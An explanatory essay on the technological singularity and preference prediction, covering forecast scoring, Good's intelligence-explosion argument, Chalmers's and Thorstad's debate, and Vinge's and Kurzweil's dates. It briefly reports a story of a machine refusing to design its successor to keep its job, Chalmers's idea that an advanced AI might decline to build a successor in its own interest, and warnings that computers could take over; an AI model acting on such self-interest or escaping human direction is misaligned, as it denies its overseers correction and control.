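# The technological singularity and computers that predict what people want: how plausible are they as long-range forecasts?

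## What the two predictions say and how a long-range forecast can be judged

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine-driven change becomes so fast that earlier forecasts are no longer reliable. Most people who predict it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it, because once machines can do the work of the engineers who design machines, the speed of human thought will no longer limit progress. A less famous prediction is that computers will come to know what a person wants, perhaps before the person does. Its everyday form is preference prediction, which means using data about a particular person to estimate what they will choose, say or want.

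Futurists have made both predictions for decades, and people still misunderstand each other when they argue about them. This is largely because "singularity" and "knowing what someone wants" each cover several claims, only some of which are easy to believe.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Mathematicians use the word "singularity" for a point where a quantity grows beyond any finite limit. For example, 1 divided by 0.1 is 10, 1 divided by 0.001 is 1,000, and the result keeps growing without limit as the divisor approaches zero. Physicists borrowed the term for the centre of a black hole. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea, traces this history in the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first applying the word to human history, in the 1950s.

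Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, treats the singularity as a limit on how far ahead people can forecast. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) describes how writers who tried to work out what technology might do kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". The wall stands where minds smarter than human ones start to shape events, because a human forecaster cannot work out in advance what such minds will think.

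Kurzweil's singularity is closer to a date on a chart. He holds that the power of information technology grows exponentially, and he extends the curves to find when they climb so steeply that they would look vertical to an unaided human. He arrives at 2045. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, and Kurzweil concedes that his growth rates stay finite, so his singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

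In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a feedback loop in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", a term that now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI improving AI, with years of advance squeezed into months or less. The loop is called recursive self-improvement, whether or not it causes such an acceleration. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports a warning from AI pioneers that the world isn't ready for a rapid intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip designs and AI that improves chip production. Software improvements feed back fastest, and improvements in chip production feed back slowest because they require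 building factories.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, examined how well these ideas fit together in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He gave each school a mild core claim and a strong claim. The core claims (change speeds up, smarter minds would make a stranger world, intelligence can improve intelligence) support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who describes the year 2099 by extending today's computing trends past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the horizon claim that such descriptions are impossible. They also contradict the runaway loop claim, since machines that did their own research would outpace the old trend.

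So someone can consistently accept one meaning and not another. Kurzweil accepts the trend and the loop but rejects the strict form of the horizon, because he finds it difficult, "although not impossible", to see past it. Vinge thought superhuman minds might also come from brain–computer interfaces, biology, or large networks of computers and their users. Any of these could create the horizon without a machine ever redesigning itself. Someone could also accept Good's loop but expect each round to yield less than the one before, so that the improvement gradually stops.

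The strict horizon claim looks like the weakest of these claims. Players weaker than Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could not reliably predict its next move, but many bad players could have predicted that it would beat them.

### What it would mean for a computer to know what someone wants

The modest claim is that a computer can predict a person's next choice. A streaming service guesses which film a subscriber will play tonight, and by midnight the service knows whether it guessed right. (It also decides which films appear at the top of the screen, so it partly causes what it predicts.)

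A more ambitious claim is that a computer can predict a person's answers to questions that person has never been asked. A model built to do this is called a digital twin. It is now usually a language model that is given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. Researchers can check its predictions by asking the person, but people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. Suppose Anna answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers when asked again two weeks later. If the model matches 60 of her original 100 answers, its raw accuracy is 60%. Dividing that by Anna's own consistency of 80% gives a normalised accuracy of 75%.

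The boldest claim is that a computer can work out what people would want if they had the facts and time to think. This claim is hard to check because an unconscious patient can't confirm a guess about which treatment she would accept, and even a healthy person who has thought a matter over may change her mind a year later.

Predicting people's choices accurately doesn't guarantee predicting their reflective wishes accurately. A program could predict every cigarette that a smoker who wants to quit will light, and still be wrong if it concluded that he wants to go on smoking. Someone can also know a person's reflective wishes without being able to predict his choices. A wife may know that her husband would hate to spend his last days on a ventilator but have no idea what he'll order for lunch.

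### The two predictions in popular lists

Similar predictions appear in the lists of future technologies that magazines and universities publish. GovTech's *Likely and Unlikely Techs in the Future (Infographic)* describes 40 predictions for the years up to 2150, issued in 2013 by BBC Future, a features site of the British broadcaster, which rated some more likely than others. Islam, in *Infographic Shows What Tech Could be in 150 Years*, picks out bionic eye implants by 2019, robot airline pilots by 2030, driverless cars by 2037 and a warning from UK universities that computers "could take over the world". A takeover is not a singularity in any of the three senses, though people often mention the two together. Neither GovTech nor Islam mentions a prediction that names the singularity, or one about machines that anticipate what people want.

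Elon University in North Carolina keeps a timeline of forecasts that futurists and scientists made between 2000 and 2006. Its overview page, *Forward 150 / Back 150*, places a "singularity" in 2026–2045. The full entry, in *Forward 150*, is headed "2045 or Beyond", which is a rather different forecast because it starts in the year the first range ends. The entry also mixes all three meanings of the term within a few paragraphs: accelerating technologies, a world past human comprehension and a loop of self-improving intelligence.

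Machines that predict what people want are harder to find in the timeline. For 2010–2014, Elon University lists fabrics that sense the wearer's mood and adjust the lights, and household gadgets that give a "personalized response". The entries for 2015 include wallpaper that responds to moods and snacks made on the spot to suit each buyer's preferences, and those for 2016–2025 include thought recognition as an everyday way to operate a computer. The entries for 2046–2150 include time travel and brain downloading, but nothing closer to preference prediction. All of these fall short of it. Mood-sensing wallpaper reacts to how a person feels without predicting what they would choose, and thought recognition detects a command the person has already formed.

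The plainest popular version of the next-choice claim comes from *The Futurist*, the magazine of the World Future Society. Its top forecast for 2013 and beyond, according to Gizmodo's *Futurist Magazine unveils its predictions for 2013 and beyond*, was that neuroscientists "may soon be able to predict what you'll do before you do it". In this version, neuroscientists make the prediction instead of a computer.

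### Five tests for a long-range forecast

Lists like these are fun to read and give a planner almost nothing to rely on. Five tests bring out why, and they apply just as well to more serious forecasts:

1. Can anyone score it?
2. Is there a mechanism that would bring it about?
3. Does the evidence cover the range of the forecast?
4. How have similar forecasts fared?
5. What would count against it?

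The best guide to scoring long-range forecasts is Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found mostly reasons why it is so hard to learn from one. The first he lists is vagueness. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is hard to score because it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was clearly wrong, since the true figure was about 370.

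The singularity has the same problem, which now matters in practice. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* recounts that in July 2026 Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, each announced that the singularity was here. Two months earlier, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had placed humanity only in its "foothills". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that none of them had defined the term. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, also quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compares the event to falling into a black hole, where the traveller crosses the point of no return and everything looks the same as before. If Bostrom is right, people living through a singularity in Vinge's sense may be unable to tell. The loop is easier to judge because researchers can measure how much of the work of improving AI systems the machines do. Shivam treats it as a yes-or-no threshold,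 crossed when a system improves its own successor without human direction. That is a bit too simple, since Altman wrote in 2025 of a "larval version" of the loop.

Kurzweil's parable of the lily pads shows how a mechanism can inform a forecast. The pads on a lake double every few days. The owner goes on holiday while they cover less than 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it. The doubling happens because each plant makes more plants. An owner who knows this can tell why the growth will continue and that it must stop at the shore, neither of which a trend line alone would show.

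The most careful forecasting research comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, but most of the questions in his Good Judgment Project ran for only one to six months. Muehlhauser concludes that we can learn little from the project about forecasts ten years out. Preference prediction has a similar problem when it moves from one subject to another. If a model predicts well which films people will like, that doesn't yet show it can predict which medical treatments they would want.

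Similar forecasts have a mixed record. Vinge repeats the writer Charles Platt's jibe that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. A 2005 technology timeline by British Telecom's futurologists, quoted by Elon University, predicted that by 2025 an AI would win a Nobel Prize, an AI would sit in the British Parliament and AIs would vote. None of this happened. But the same futurologists were too cautious about internet use, expecting 1 billion users in 2010 when there were about 2 billion. Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020) suggests that a different group of experts focused on the wrong things and badly underrated the internet's effect on people's intelligence and emotional lives in their 2005–2011 forecasts.

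Vinge described evidence that would count against his prediction. If no singularity were coming, he wrote, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the design work needed for further gains. By contrast, suppose a salesman claims that his program knows what customers want. When a customer says she doesn't want what it predicted, he replies that the program knows her better than she knows herself. Nothing she could say would count against his claim, so it is worth very little.

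### Calibration and base rates

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each and about 70 of them occur, she is well calibrated. If 50 occur, she is overconfident. A count of correct predictions is therefore uninformative without the stated probabilities. As Muehlhauser notes, getting half your predictions right shows good calibration if you were 50% confident in them, but overconfidence if you were 90% confident.

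A common way to measure the difference is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster who says 90% every time and is right half the time scores 0.01 for each hit and 0.81 for each miss, for an average of 0.41. Someone who says 50% every time does better, with a score of 0.25.

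The shrugger is also perfectly calibrated on those questions, but the shrugger's forecasts are useless. Forecasters should therefore be compared with a baseline, such as a simple extension of the past trend, a poll of educated people, or what Tetlock calls a dart-throwing chimp, which picks at random and gets a question with three possible answers right a third of the time.

Judging a forecaster's calibration requires many forecasts. A system that predicts choices can make thousands in a day, and its owners can check them by evening. The singularity is a single event, so nobody can be well calibrated on it. The best anyone can do is look at the forecaster's record on other questions and other people's records on similar ones.

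That second figure is a base rate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) a historian finds 40 old forecasts that machines would gain some dramatic ability within twenty years, and 4 came true on time. The base rate is 10%, and a new forecast of the same sort should start at that probability. Evidence can then raise or lower it. Suppose researchers find evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the forecast is on course as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so the event is still less likely than not.

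People can then disagree about which 40 forecasts to include. A sceptic would include decades of failed promises about AI. Kurzweil would include the human genome. In 1990, biochemists doubted that anyone could transcribe it within fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, but the work was essentially complete by 2003. Both examples are real, but Muehlhauser complains that most writing about long-range forecasting uses examples picked to suit the conclusion. The remedy is to decide which forecasts count as similar before looking at how they turned out.

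### Possible, plausible, and probable by a date

Something is possible if no known fact or law rules it out. It is plausible if someone can describe a way for it to happen in which each step has some support. It is probable by a given year if it has a more than 50% chance of happening before then. People regularly treat arguments that something is possible as arguments that it is probable by a given year.

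The physicist Amos Ori said in 2005 that the laws of physics do not rule out time travel, and added that this didn't mean he knew how to do it. Elon University lists his remark under "2050 and Beyond", on a page that introduces its contents as changes experts thought highly likely. The heading and introduction make a claim about what is possible look like a dated forecast that experts agree on.

People use words like "possibly" and "likely" for very different degrees of confidence, and a number helps only if it comes with a date. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites an analysis of more than 8,000 predictions, from which some people conclude that there is a roughly 50% chance of human-level AI "within a few decades", which could mean twenty years or forty. A person can, without contradiction, give an intelligence explosion a 60% chance of happening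 eventually and a 15% chance of happening by 2045. If the 60% is quoted without "eventually", it will sound like a forecast for the 2040s, with four times the probability that person gives for 2045.

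## I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who coined the term "intelligence explosion", defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that an intelligence explosion would follow.

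His argument takes up three sentences of a long paper that is mostly about the brain and memory. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on, without the gains petering out.
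5. Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine.
6. So there will be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the point about design. But he only implied that the gains would keep coming, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from Oxford University. Most of the later dispute is about this unstated claim.

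### Good's dates and what became of them

In 1959, Good had already described a machine designing a better machine, followed by an "explosion", in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he guessed that this would happen in 1978, "for what it is worth". He reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one to match the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one.

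By 1965 the predicted date had moved to the end of the century. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that engineers could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation, so his step from a machine as intelligent as a person to one far more intelligent than anyone rests on a guess about price.

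In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still cited the argument that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within a few decades. None had been built by 1978 or by 2000.

How badly does this count against him? "More probable than not" could mean 51% or 90%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a miss at 51% costs 0.26 and a miss at 90% costs 0.81. Good never gave the number, so nobody can say which he earned. He does deserve some credit for the details. He expected a very large artificial neural network that did many things at once, handled ordinary language with ease and learned partly from positive and negative reinforcement. That is a fair description of the leading AI systems of 2026. (He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.)

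The missed deadline is evidence that Good underestimated how hard it would be to build the first machine, but it is very weak evidence about what such a machine would do next.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument so that critics could see which claims to dispute. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He claims that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

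Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI at all. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on what David Chalmers calls an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain isn't either, since a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. This part of the argument has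 aged well, as developers now routinely do both.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to every step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into two kinds:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a world war, a technological disaster or a shortage of energy or money.
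- Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to go on, or a desire to stop. People might lose interest or ban the research, and an AI+ might decide that creating a successor isn't in its interests.

Good knew of a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers takes the worry more seriously and thinks motivational defeaters such as this are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion.

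Chalmers counts diminishing returns as a "structural obstacle" rather than a defeater. The same category includes the possibilities that intelligence has an upper limit near the human level and that humans aren't clever enough to start the process. So the claim that "absent defeaters, there will be AI++" is bolder than it sounds. It could be false even in a world with peace, money and willing researchers, if each improvement turned out smaller than the last.

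### Does a cleverer machine design better machines?

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine is better than people at designing machines, so if people designed it, it can design something better than itself. The definition doesn't imply that the improvement will continue, because the next machine may be more intelligent in some general way without being a better designer.

Chalmers admits that the two might not go together, but he thinks small differences in ability can have large effects. His example is the relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who designs nothing of importance.

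Turing's example doesn't show a mind producing a greater mind, because the machines built from designs like his were far less intelligent than he was. He also built on the work of earlier mathematicians, and it took teams of engineers to turn such designs into working machines. A designer's intelligence helps only with the parts of the job that thinking can speed up. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. A researcher who is twice as clever may choose a better run, but still has to wait for it to finish.

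Chalmers's partial answer is that the link between intelligence and design skill only has to hold within one family of machines that people know how to start, not for every possible machine. That makes his claim easier to believe, but someone still has to find such a family.

### When every generation improves and the total levels off

To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the gains compound. If each machine were 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original designer.

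Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10% might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the one that designed it, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

The table compares three lines of machines that all start with a score of 1. In one, the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In another, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the last, every machine scores 10% more than the one before.

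| Generations after the start | Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8... | Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4... | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.83 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 2.08 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 3.02 | 2.59 |
| 100 | just under 2 | 5.20 | 13,781 |

When each gain is half the previous one, it covers half of the remaining distance to 2, so the score gets arbitrarily close to 2 but never reaches it.

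Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink every time, but Ord uses a series of this kind to show that shrinking gains can still add up without limit. Together, 1/3 and 1/4 come to more than 1/2, as do the next four gains, the next eight, and so on. But each additional half takes about twice as many generations as the one before, so the growth is too slow to call an explosion. To reach a score of 100, the line would need a 44-digit number of generations.

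So even if each machine designs a better one, progress could stop, continue slowly forever, or explode. The early results don't show which will happen, because after three generations the line that will reach 13,781 is in last place.

The timescale also depends on how long each generation takes. The 49 generations that take Chalmers's compounding line past 100 would last about half a century at one year each, or about four years at one month each. Chalmers describes an extreme case in which machines also double in speed each time, so that one generation takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. He accepts that physics rules this out. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time close to zero, and shows that with any minimum time per generation, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time, though it could still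 be extremely fast.

### Thorstad's objection

Chalmers called the proportionality thesis perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his article, he expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders haven't adequately supported. Growth would have to be both fast and long-lasting to get that far, and he thinks whoever predicts it should provide the evidence. He therefore doesn't need to prove that the gains would shrink.

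This criticism of Chalmers is fair, because he supports the proportionality thesis mostly with the Turing example and his judgement that it is plausible.

Thorstad's other main target is Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the difficulty of improving a system its "recalcitrance". According to *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom suggests that machine intelligence has been doubling every 18 months. On that assumption, a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more powerful. Thorstad replies that fifty years of enormous improvements in hardware have brought much smaller, diminishing gains in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising.

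Chan and colleagues report a similar pattern in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress has required much more research labour over time because researchers find the easy improvements first.

That is good evidence against assuming that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. It is weaker evidence about Good's loop, because people did nearly all of the research for most of those fifty years. In the loop, better machines also mean more and better researchers. If improvements become twice as hard to find but the research workforce becomes four times as productive, progress still speeds up. Thorstad is right that neither Good nor Chalmers answered whether the workforce would grow fast enough, which is a question for growth models and data.

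### Intelligence may not be a single quantity

Both sides of that dispute treat intelligence as a single quantity, like weight, that can double or grow slowly. Many researchers deny that it is a single property. Psychologists do find that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but Chalmers notes that this pattern may not hold in machines.

Good's definition partly avoids the problem, because a machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity is ahead of humans however anyone weights the activities. But one of its successors might be better at mathematics and worse at judging people than the machine that designed it, and then there is no simple answer to which is more intelligent.

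Even when researchers agree on what to measure, they may disagree on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where strength is usually measured in Elo points and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves at a steady rate in Elo points, but the same program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about ten every decade.

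The choice of scale can even turn levelling off into an explosion. Take a machine that gets half of its tasks wrong, and let each generation halve the rate of mistakes. The share of correct answers goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5%, with ever smaller gains and a ceiling at 100%. Meanwhile the average number of tasks per mistake goes from 2 to 4 to 8 and keeps doubling for ever. (Ord makes the point with a similar pair of measures.)

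This is a problem for Bostrom's doubling time and for Thorstad's claim that the returns have been diminishing, since "diminishing" has a definite meaning only relative to a scale. It is also a problem for the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers acknowledges. If his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He asks for a scale that fits our intuitions about what counts as much more intelligent, but those intuitions are vague.

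### The loop needs only skill at AI research

The best reply to this objection is to restate the argument without relying on intelligence. Chalmers shows that it works with any ability that helps to produce more of itself, and suggests programming as an example. If people can create a system that programs better than they do, and better programmers can create proportionally better programmers, then programming ability will explode, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

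Chan and colleagues describe the modern version of the argument in terms of labour. AI systems that can do AI research add to the research workforce. That workforce makes the systems better and cheaper to run, which enlarges the workforce again. The systems would not need every human ability for this to happen. They estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

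The machines may not have to become more intelligent than people. Ord points out that several recent models describe growth in efficiency. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. If they find a way to run the same researchers on half the computing power, the company can run two million on the same chips. If those two million halve the requirement again, it can run four million. Ord calls this a "labour explosion", and adds that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

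This reply preserves the loop but narrows the conclusion to an explosion in skill at AI research, or in the number of researchers. People mostly care about other things, such as whether machines could cure diseases or win wars. Ord doubts that current methods, even with unlimited computing power, would succeed at tasks where there is no clean way to score the results. Chan and colleagues expect a similar difficulty in biology, where experiments are slow and expensive. Chalmers answers that machines excellent at design might create other machines with the missing abilities. That seems likely enough for some abilities, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

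Chalmers also has a good reply to the objection that growth can't go on for ever. If a hundredfold increase is enough for superintelligence, the gains only have to continue until then. Good would be wrong if the ceiling on intelligence were twice the human level, but a ceiling a million times the human level would make no practical difference to people. In 1962 Good had considered whether there was a ceiling and thought it "odds on" that there wasn't. But he also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, like a company that has grown too large.

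### What reasoning can settle and what needs measuring

Even without data, Good's argument shows that there is no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level merely because humans built the first ones. If a machine is better than every human at designing machines, then the best machine humans can design isn't the best one possible, and human ability no longer limits later machines. Bowden overlooked this when he compared an intelligent machine to an expensive baby.

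"Unquestionably" is justified only for that first better machine. Even Yudkowsky, who takes the loop very seriously, treats the returns from using intelligence to produce more intelligence as an open problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Two people can accept Good's whole definition and still disagree about whether the line of machines will stall at 21% above the human level or pass a hundred times that level, and more thought about the definition won't settle the question.

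Researchers testing Good's argument would have to use one measure of AI research skill throughout, and record how much each generation of machines improves, how long it takes, and how much research labour and computing power go into it. They would also have to check whether machines that get better at AI research also get better at other things. If machines took over most of the research and the gains per generation kept shrinking while the time per generation stayed the same, that would count heavily against an explosion. Good had no such measurements in 1965 because no machine was yet doing any AI research.

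## Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates for the singularity

Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil based their dates on a measurable trend, the growth in how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, whereas I. J. Good guessed at his. Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030, and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

### Vinge's window

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He gave years because a forecaster can keep repeating "within thirty years" indefinitely.

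Vinge published no calculation, but he described a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation ran in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. That range, 2002 to 2032, is close to Vinge's. A few participants thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. A few others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case those computers might be ten billion times too weak.

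Vinge thought that if those last few were right, there might never be a singularity, and hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The speed of a single processor did mostly stall in that decade, but engineers kept total performance growing by running many processors at once. So the warning sign Vinge proposed didn't appear in the form that would have refuted his forecast.

Vinge also expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached. This is a poor test of whether a singularity is coming, because ordinary automation, such as a spreadsheet replacing a bookkeeper, would do the same without one.

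Vinge's window has four years left. If the event he predicted hasn't happened by then, it will be hard to say how badly he did, because he said he would be "surprised" rather than giving a probability. Someone who would be surprised by rain might give it a 20% chance or a 2% chance. Vinge leaned towards the later years because he thought the software would take many false starts and would probably arrive only after the hardware was much more powerful than a brain.

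### Kurzweil's calculation

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's forecasts that by 2029 AI will match people at everything they can do, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

The method is easiest to follow in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how many calculations per second each would deliver for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He then plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where each step up means ten times more and anything that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line.

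Kurzweil's points curve upwards a little, because the doubling itself was speeding up. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He calls this "double exponential" growth and fits a curve to it. If $1,000 buys 10ⁿ calculations per second, then

n = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For the year 2000 this gives 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

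In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses a rounder 10¹⁶. The curve reaches that figure at the very end of 2022, and he gives the date as 2023. It reaches 10²⁶, his figure for ten billion brains, in 2049.

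The same appendix contains a second, higher estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. The lower figure is for copying what each region of the brain does. Simulating the details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ calculations per second, 1,000 times more. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys that much between 2031 and 2032, so underestimating the brain by a factor of 1,000 would delay his date by less than nine years. He likes to make this point on stage. Fortune reports him telling an audience that anything that doubles every year grows 1,000-fold in ten years, and that scientists keep missing this.

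He is right about that if the growth rate holds. The next table uses his starting point of 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000 but varies both the growth rate and the estimate of the brain's computing power.

| Calculations per second in a brain | Kurzweil's curve | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2013 | 2012 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2022 | 2044 |
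| 10¹⁹ | 2031–32 | 2032 | 2064 |

Lengthening the doubling time from one year to two moves the middle date by 22 years, much more than a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain would. Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends less on the arguments about how neurons compute than on whether the price of computing keeps falling on schedule.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 a computer costing about $6,000 would perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blogger's review, compares this forecast with a top-end iMac Pro, which cost more than $10,000 and managed about 1.1 × 10¹³, some 1,800 times too slow. Kurzweil might reply that his figures after 2000 assume a simpler kind of calculation, suited to neural networks and at least 100 times cheaper. Even with a hundredfold allowance, the machine is 18 times too slow, or about four doublings behind.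 His forecast for supercomputers was closer. He expected one to reach 20 million billion operations per second by 2009, and IBM's Sequoia was due to reach that speed in 2012.

None of this is enough by itself to establish the dates 2029 or 2045. Kurzweil says that brain-sized hardware won't think without the right software. The route he found most compelling was to copy the brain's design by scanning it, first in thin frozen slices and later with robots the size of blood cells that would travel through the capillaries. His chart projects when the hardware will be cheap, but the date for human-level AI also depends on a guess about when the software will be ready, because there is no comparable trend to extrapolate.

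The sixteen years between Kurzweil's two dates, 2029 and 2045, are also odd. He wrote that a machine with human-level intelligence "will necessarily soar past it", because it can copy its skills to other machines and already runs faster than neurons do. If so, progress should speed up sharply soon after 2029. The 2045 date makes more sense if progress stays on the old hardware trend. Yudkowsky complained about this inconsistency in 2007.

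### Straight lines and S-curves

The usual complaint about these forecasts is that they are mere extrapolation, which is a weak objection by itself because every forecast extends something from the past. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), for example, describes the singularity as the result of following exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Better critics explain why this particular exponential trend should slow.

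Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, argues that growth in the real world follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then flattening as it approaches a limit. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. If two technologies both start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000, they stand at 32 and 31 after five years, too close for anyone measuring them to tell which is which. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. Ord describes the cause of the flattening as an extra term in the equation, for something like overcrowding, that starts out tiny and eventually dominates.

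Kurzweil agrees that each way of building computers follows an S-curve, and he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. But he argues that when one method stalls, engineers have strong reasons to find another, and the next S-curve begins where the last one flattened. By his count this has already happened four times, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. In his view, the S-curves together form a curve that keeps climbing. He concedes that computing has physical limits but says nobody will reach them until late this century.

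Four successful handovers are evidence for a fifth, and Modis's argument doesn't rule one out. But all four come from one field, which Kurzweil chose because it had grown for a century. They also don't guarantee that the next method will be ready on time. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over. Engineers now stack some chips, but most of the gains since then have come from ordinary silicon in specialised chips that do many calculations at once.

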